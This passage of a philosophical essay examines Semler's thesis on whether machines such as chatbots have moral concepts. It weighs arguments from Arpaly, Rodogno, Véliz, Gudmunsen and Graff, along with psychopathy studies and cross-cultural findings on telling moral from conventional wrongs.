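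The two abilities can also come apart in the other direction. Someone may know that causing pain is a reason against an act but struggle to read faces, and so miss the pain in front of them. The table compares this person with four other cases from Semler's thesis, though the entries for sorting are partly inferences from what the thesis says about each:

| Case | Sorts moral from other matters? | Notices the feature? | Treats it as a moral reason? |
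|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot that classifies promises | Yes, when asked | No | No |
| A person who struggles to read faces | Yes | Often not | Yes, once they know |
| A robot vacuum that steers round people | No | Only as an obstacle | No |
| A toddler who shares toys to get playmates | No | Perhaps | No, only as a means to play |
| Huckleberry Finn, who hides Jim | Yes | Yes | Yes, without realising it |

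The last case comes from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's discussion of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck has grown up believing that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he can't bring himself to do it. Huck knows that this is a moral matter and gets the verdict wrong, but on Arpaly's reading he responds to what makes helping Jim right. His conscious classification of the case plays no part in why he does the right thing. Semler thinks that Huck responds to moral reasons but doesn't yet understand morality well enough to deserve praise.

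It is hard to tell from what a machine writes whether it treats a feature as a reason. Semler discusses an experiment in which Tanmay and colleagues gave GPT-4 a questionnaire based on Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. The model had to resolve dilemmas and pick the considerations that mattered most, and the researchers placed its reasoning at the level of graduate students. Semler objects that naming a consideration doesn't show that the consideration influenced the answer. The training data may also have contained discussions of Kohlberg's stages and dilemmas of similar structure.

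A better test is to change a morally relevant fact and see whether the machine's decision changes. For example, an agent dividing money between two people should divide it differently after learning that one of them has robbed the other. Even this test isn't conclusive for chatbots if Semler is right that human ratings lead them, at best, to act in line with moral reasons but not for those reasons.

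None of this means that having moral concepts requires treating a feature as a reason. Semler requires that for moral responsibility, which is a higher standard. But some philosophers think that having the concept of moral wrongness requires more than using it correctly.

### Does grasping wrongness require feeling?

Rodogno (2016) holds that nobody can use the concept "morally wrong" correctly without mastering when certain emotions are appropriate. In Semler's presentation, the argument rests on an analogy with colour. Suppose a blind woman has a device that reports the frequency of the light from everything she touches. She could label ripe tomatoes "red" and make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But she couldn't grasp why one colour feels calming and another doesn't, because that depends on what the colours look like. Similarly, someone who had never felt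 guilt or indignation could label acts "wrong" and miss part of what the label means.

This would count against any machine that lacks phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. Semler makes three replies.

One reply is that the analogy sets the standard too high. In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers who argue about whether she learns something new when she first sees red take it for granted that she already has the concept of red. This reply is convincing, because although Mary may lack something, she can wonder what red looks like, and she couldn't do so without the concept.

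Semler also replies that the blind woman can learn the missing connections. She can find out that blue calms people and study why, and she might even work out that red suggests anger because it is the colour of fire and blood. This reply holds for connections that people have already described, but it is less convincing for new ones. She might not know, for example, that a particular shade of green makes a hospital ward feel sickly. A machine that has learned about guilt from novels and letters may have a similar gap, which would be most likely to show up in cases that nobody has written about.

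The third reply appeals to a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly as a person does but has no experiences. It would use the word "wrong" just as people do, so correct use can't require consciousness. This reply is the weakest because it assumes that such a being is possible. Rodogno could also say that the zombie uses the word without having the concept. But Rodogno, as cited by Semler, defines having a concept as using it appropriately, and by that definition the zombie has the concept.

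The colour analogy supports the more modest claim that emotions must exist somewhere in the community, though not in everyone who uses moral concepts. The blind woman can learn what "red" means because sighted people established how to use the word. If nobody had ever seen anything, people might have had a word for that range of frequencies but not our concept of red. Likewise, a machine may be able to learn the concept of wrongness only because people who feel guilt and indignation already use it.

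### Moral zombies

Carissa Véliz argues in a 2021 paper that algorithms are "moral zombies" because they can't feel pleasure or pain. In her view, a moral agent has to feel moved by moral reasons. It needn't have experienced every kind of suffering, but it needs some sense of what pain is to understand why causing it matters.

Semler answers that people often decide without feeling any pull, for instance when they think a problem through from a distance. If we learned that a woman had made a long series of sensible moral decisions with no feelings guiding her, we wouldn't conclude that she had ignored the reasons. Feelings can also mislead, as when fear makes somebody act unjustly.

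Semler argues that our own experience contributes less to our moral understanding than we suppose, which bears on whether an agent needs at least some experience of pain to have moral concepts. Having been sad isn't enough to understand depression, and someone who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters that somebody is one. People can also see that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without having any idea what its suffering is like.

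These examples show that an agent doesn't need to have had the same experience as the person or animal it affects. They don't show that an agent with no experience at all could understand, because everyone in the examples has felt something. Semler admits this, calls the claim to some extent speculative, and asks defenders of the requirement to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough.

Véliz's view therefore still stands, but it is about moral agency, which requires more than having moral concepts. Someone could accept that a machine will never be a moral agent because it feels nothing, and still think it knows which matters are moral.

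Gudmunsen (2023), in the University of Leeds thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, also denies that moral agents must be conscious, but for a different reason. Gudmunsen argues that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency because people competently decide who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. Critics reply that people do know that other humans are conscious, and that a concept can have conditions that are hard to check. Gudmunsen therefore limits the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much harder to establish. But people are also much less competent at deciding which non-humans are moral agents, as disagreements about dogs and apes show, so the narrower argument supports Semler only modestly.

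### A shared form of life

Graff's objection, which Semler answers in a footnote, rests on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of a form of life rather than on feelings. A form of life is the background of activities and reactions that people share and that makes their words intelligible. Graff argues that AI systems have no part in this shared practical understanding, so in new situations they may miss the morally relevant features or weigh them in unexpected ways. On this view, better training couldn't remove the barrier, even in principle.

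A care home might use a program to assign seats in the dining room. A resident dies in the morning, and by lunch the program has given her chair to someone new. No rule forbids this. People who have sat at a table with an empty place after a death know why the staff would leave the chair empty for a few days, but hardly anyone would think to write the reason down.

Graff may well be right about the kind of error to expect. The small 2025 study in which models lost their advantage over people on unfamiliar scenarios fits the prediction. Graff's claim about principle is harder to accept. People write a great deal about grief, including about empty chairs, and a model trained on this writing absorbs part of the form of life in which "respect" has its meaning. Nobody can say in advance how much it will miss. Semler more cautiously holds that existing systems lack the necessary sensitivity but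 that nothing rules it out for later ones, and this fits the evidence better.

### People who can sort and may not care

Psychopaths are a human test of whether sorting moral cases from non-moral ones is enough for a full grasp of morality. They feel little guilt or empathy, yet many of them know well what other people condemn.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the moral/conventional task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders. Only the other offenders distinguished moral violations from conventional ones. Blair had expected the psychopaths to treat moral violations as conventional, but they treated conventional violations as if they were moral. The psychopaths were also much less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained their answers.

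An error in this direction may not come from ignorance, because an offender who wants to seem reformed has a motive to condemn everything, including talking in class. In a 2012 forced-choice study of 109 prisoners, Eyal Aharoni, who later ran the Moral Turing Test on GPT-4, and his colleagues told participants how many of the listed acts were moral violations and asked them to say which, so they could no longer condemn everything. A prisoner's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he sorted the acts, though some components of the score did, as did IQ.

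Aharoni's study was larger and dealt better with prisoners trying to impress the researchers, so it is the stronger evidence about whether psychopaths can sort moral violations from conventional ones. But its forced-choice test is easier to pass. If the moral violations on the list are worse than the conventional ones, a participant can succeed by picking the most serious acts without thinking about authority or victims. Semler is rightly cautious about this literature as a whole because there are few studies, their findings often conflict, and nobody knows whether psychopaths believe the moral judgements they report.

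If Aharoni's result holds up, Semler's account plausibly describes psychopaths as people who have moral concepts but don't respond to moral reasons. Semler suggests that they may simply be bad moral agents, who apply the concepts correctly but choose not to act on them or lack the motivation. The result would be harder for Rodogno to explain, since his account implies that people with blunted moral emotions should use "morally wrong" badly. He could answer that psychopaths have some emotions, or that they use the word in the borrowed sense R.M. Hare described, where calling an act "wrong" means only that other people call it wrong.

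A model could sort every case correctly just by copying how other people use moral words, and a sorting test couldn't detect this. Asking for reasons, as Blair did, is a better test, because psychopaths answered differently from other offenders. However, language models write fluently about victims, so their explanations are weaker evidence of moral concepts than a prisoner's.

### People who sort differently

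Shweder's participants in Bhubaneswar and Chicago disagreed about whether a widow's eating fish is a moral matter. This is a problem for the claim that having moral concepts requires sorting such cases correctly, because it implies that one of the two groups lacks moral concepts, which is implausible. The groups can disagree about the case only if they mean much the same thing by "moral".

Semler's thesis makes the related point that perhaps no two people have exactly the same concept of moral wrongness. People differ in how closely they connect it with lying and in how much weight they give to harm, fairness and justice. This is hard to reconcile with the article's requirement that anyone with moral concepts be able to tell moral norms from conventional ones, unless the requirement covers only the clear cases.

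Requiring correct sorting, even of clear cases, is a little too strong a test for having moral concepts. Suppose Amos grew up in a sect that treats every rule as God's command, so he thinks wearing buttons is wrong just as theft is. Asked Turiel's questions, he would say that buttons are wrong in every country, even if the elders permitted them. He would fail the test. But Amos keeps his promises, resents unfair treatment and forgives people who apologise. He has the concept of moral wrongness and a mistaken belief about how much God forbids. He would also sort some cases correctly. For example, he doesn't think playing the violin badly is a sin.

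Having moral concepts therefore seems to require the ability to tell moral wrongs from some other kinds of fault, but these need not be breaches of convention. A model that confuses etiquette with morality could be like Amos, while one that also calls a clumsy grip on the bow immoral would have a more basic problem. To find out which kind of model they have, a researcher would have to ask it why it classified a case as it did. A model that treats the widow's fish as a matter of diet should at least be able to explain what her neighbours think she has done to her husband.
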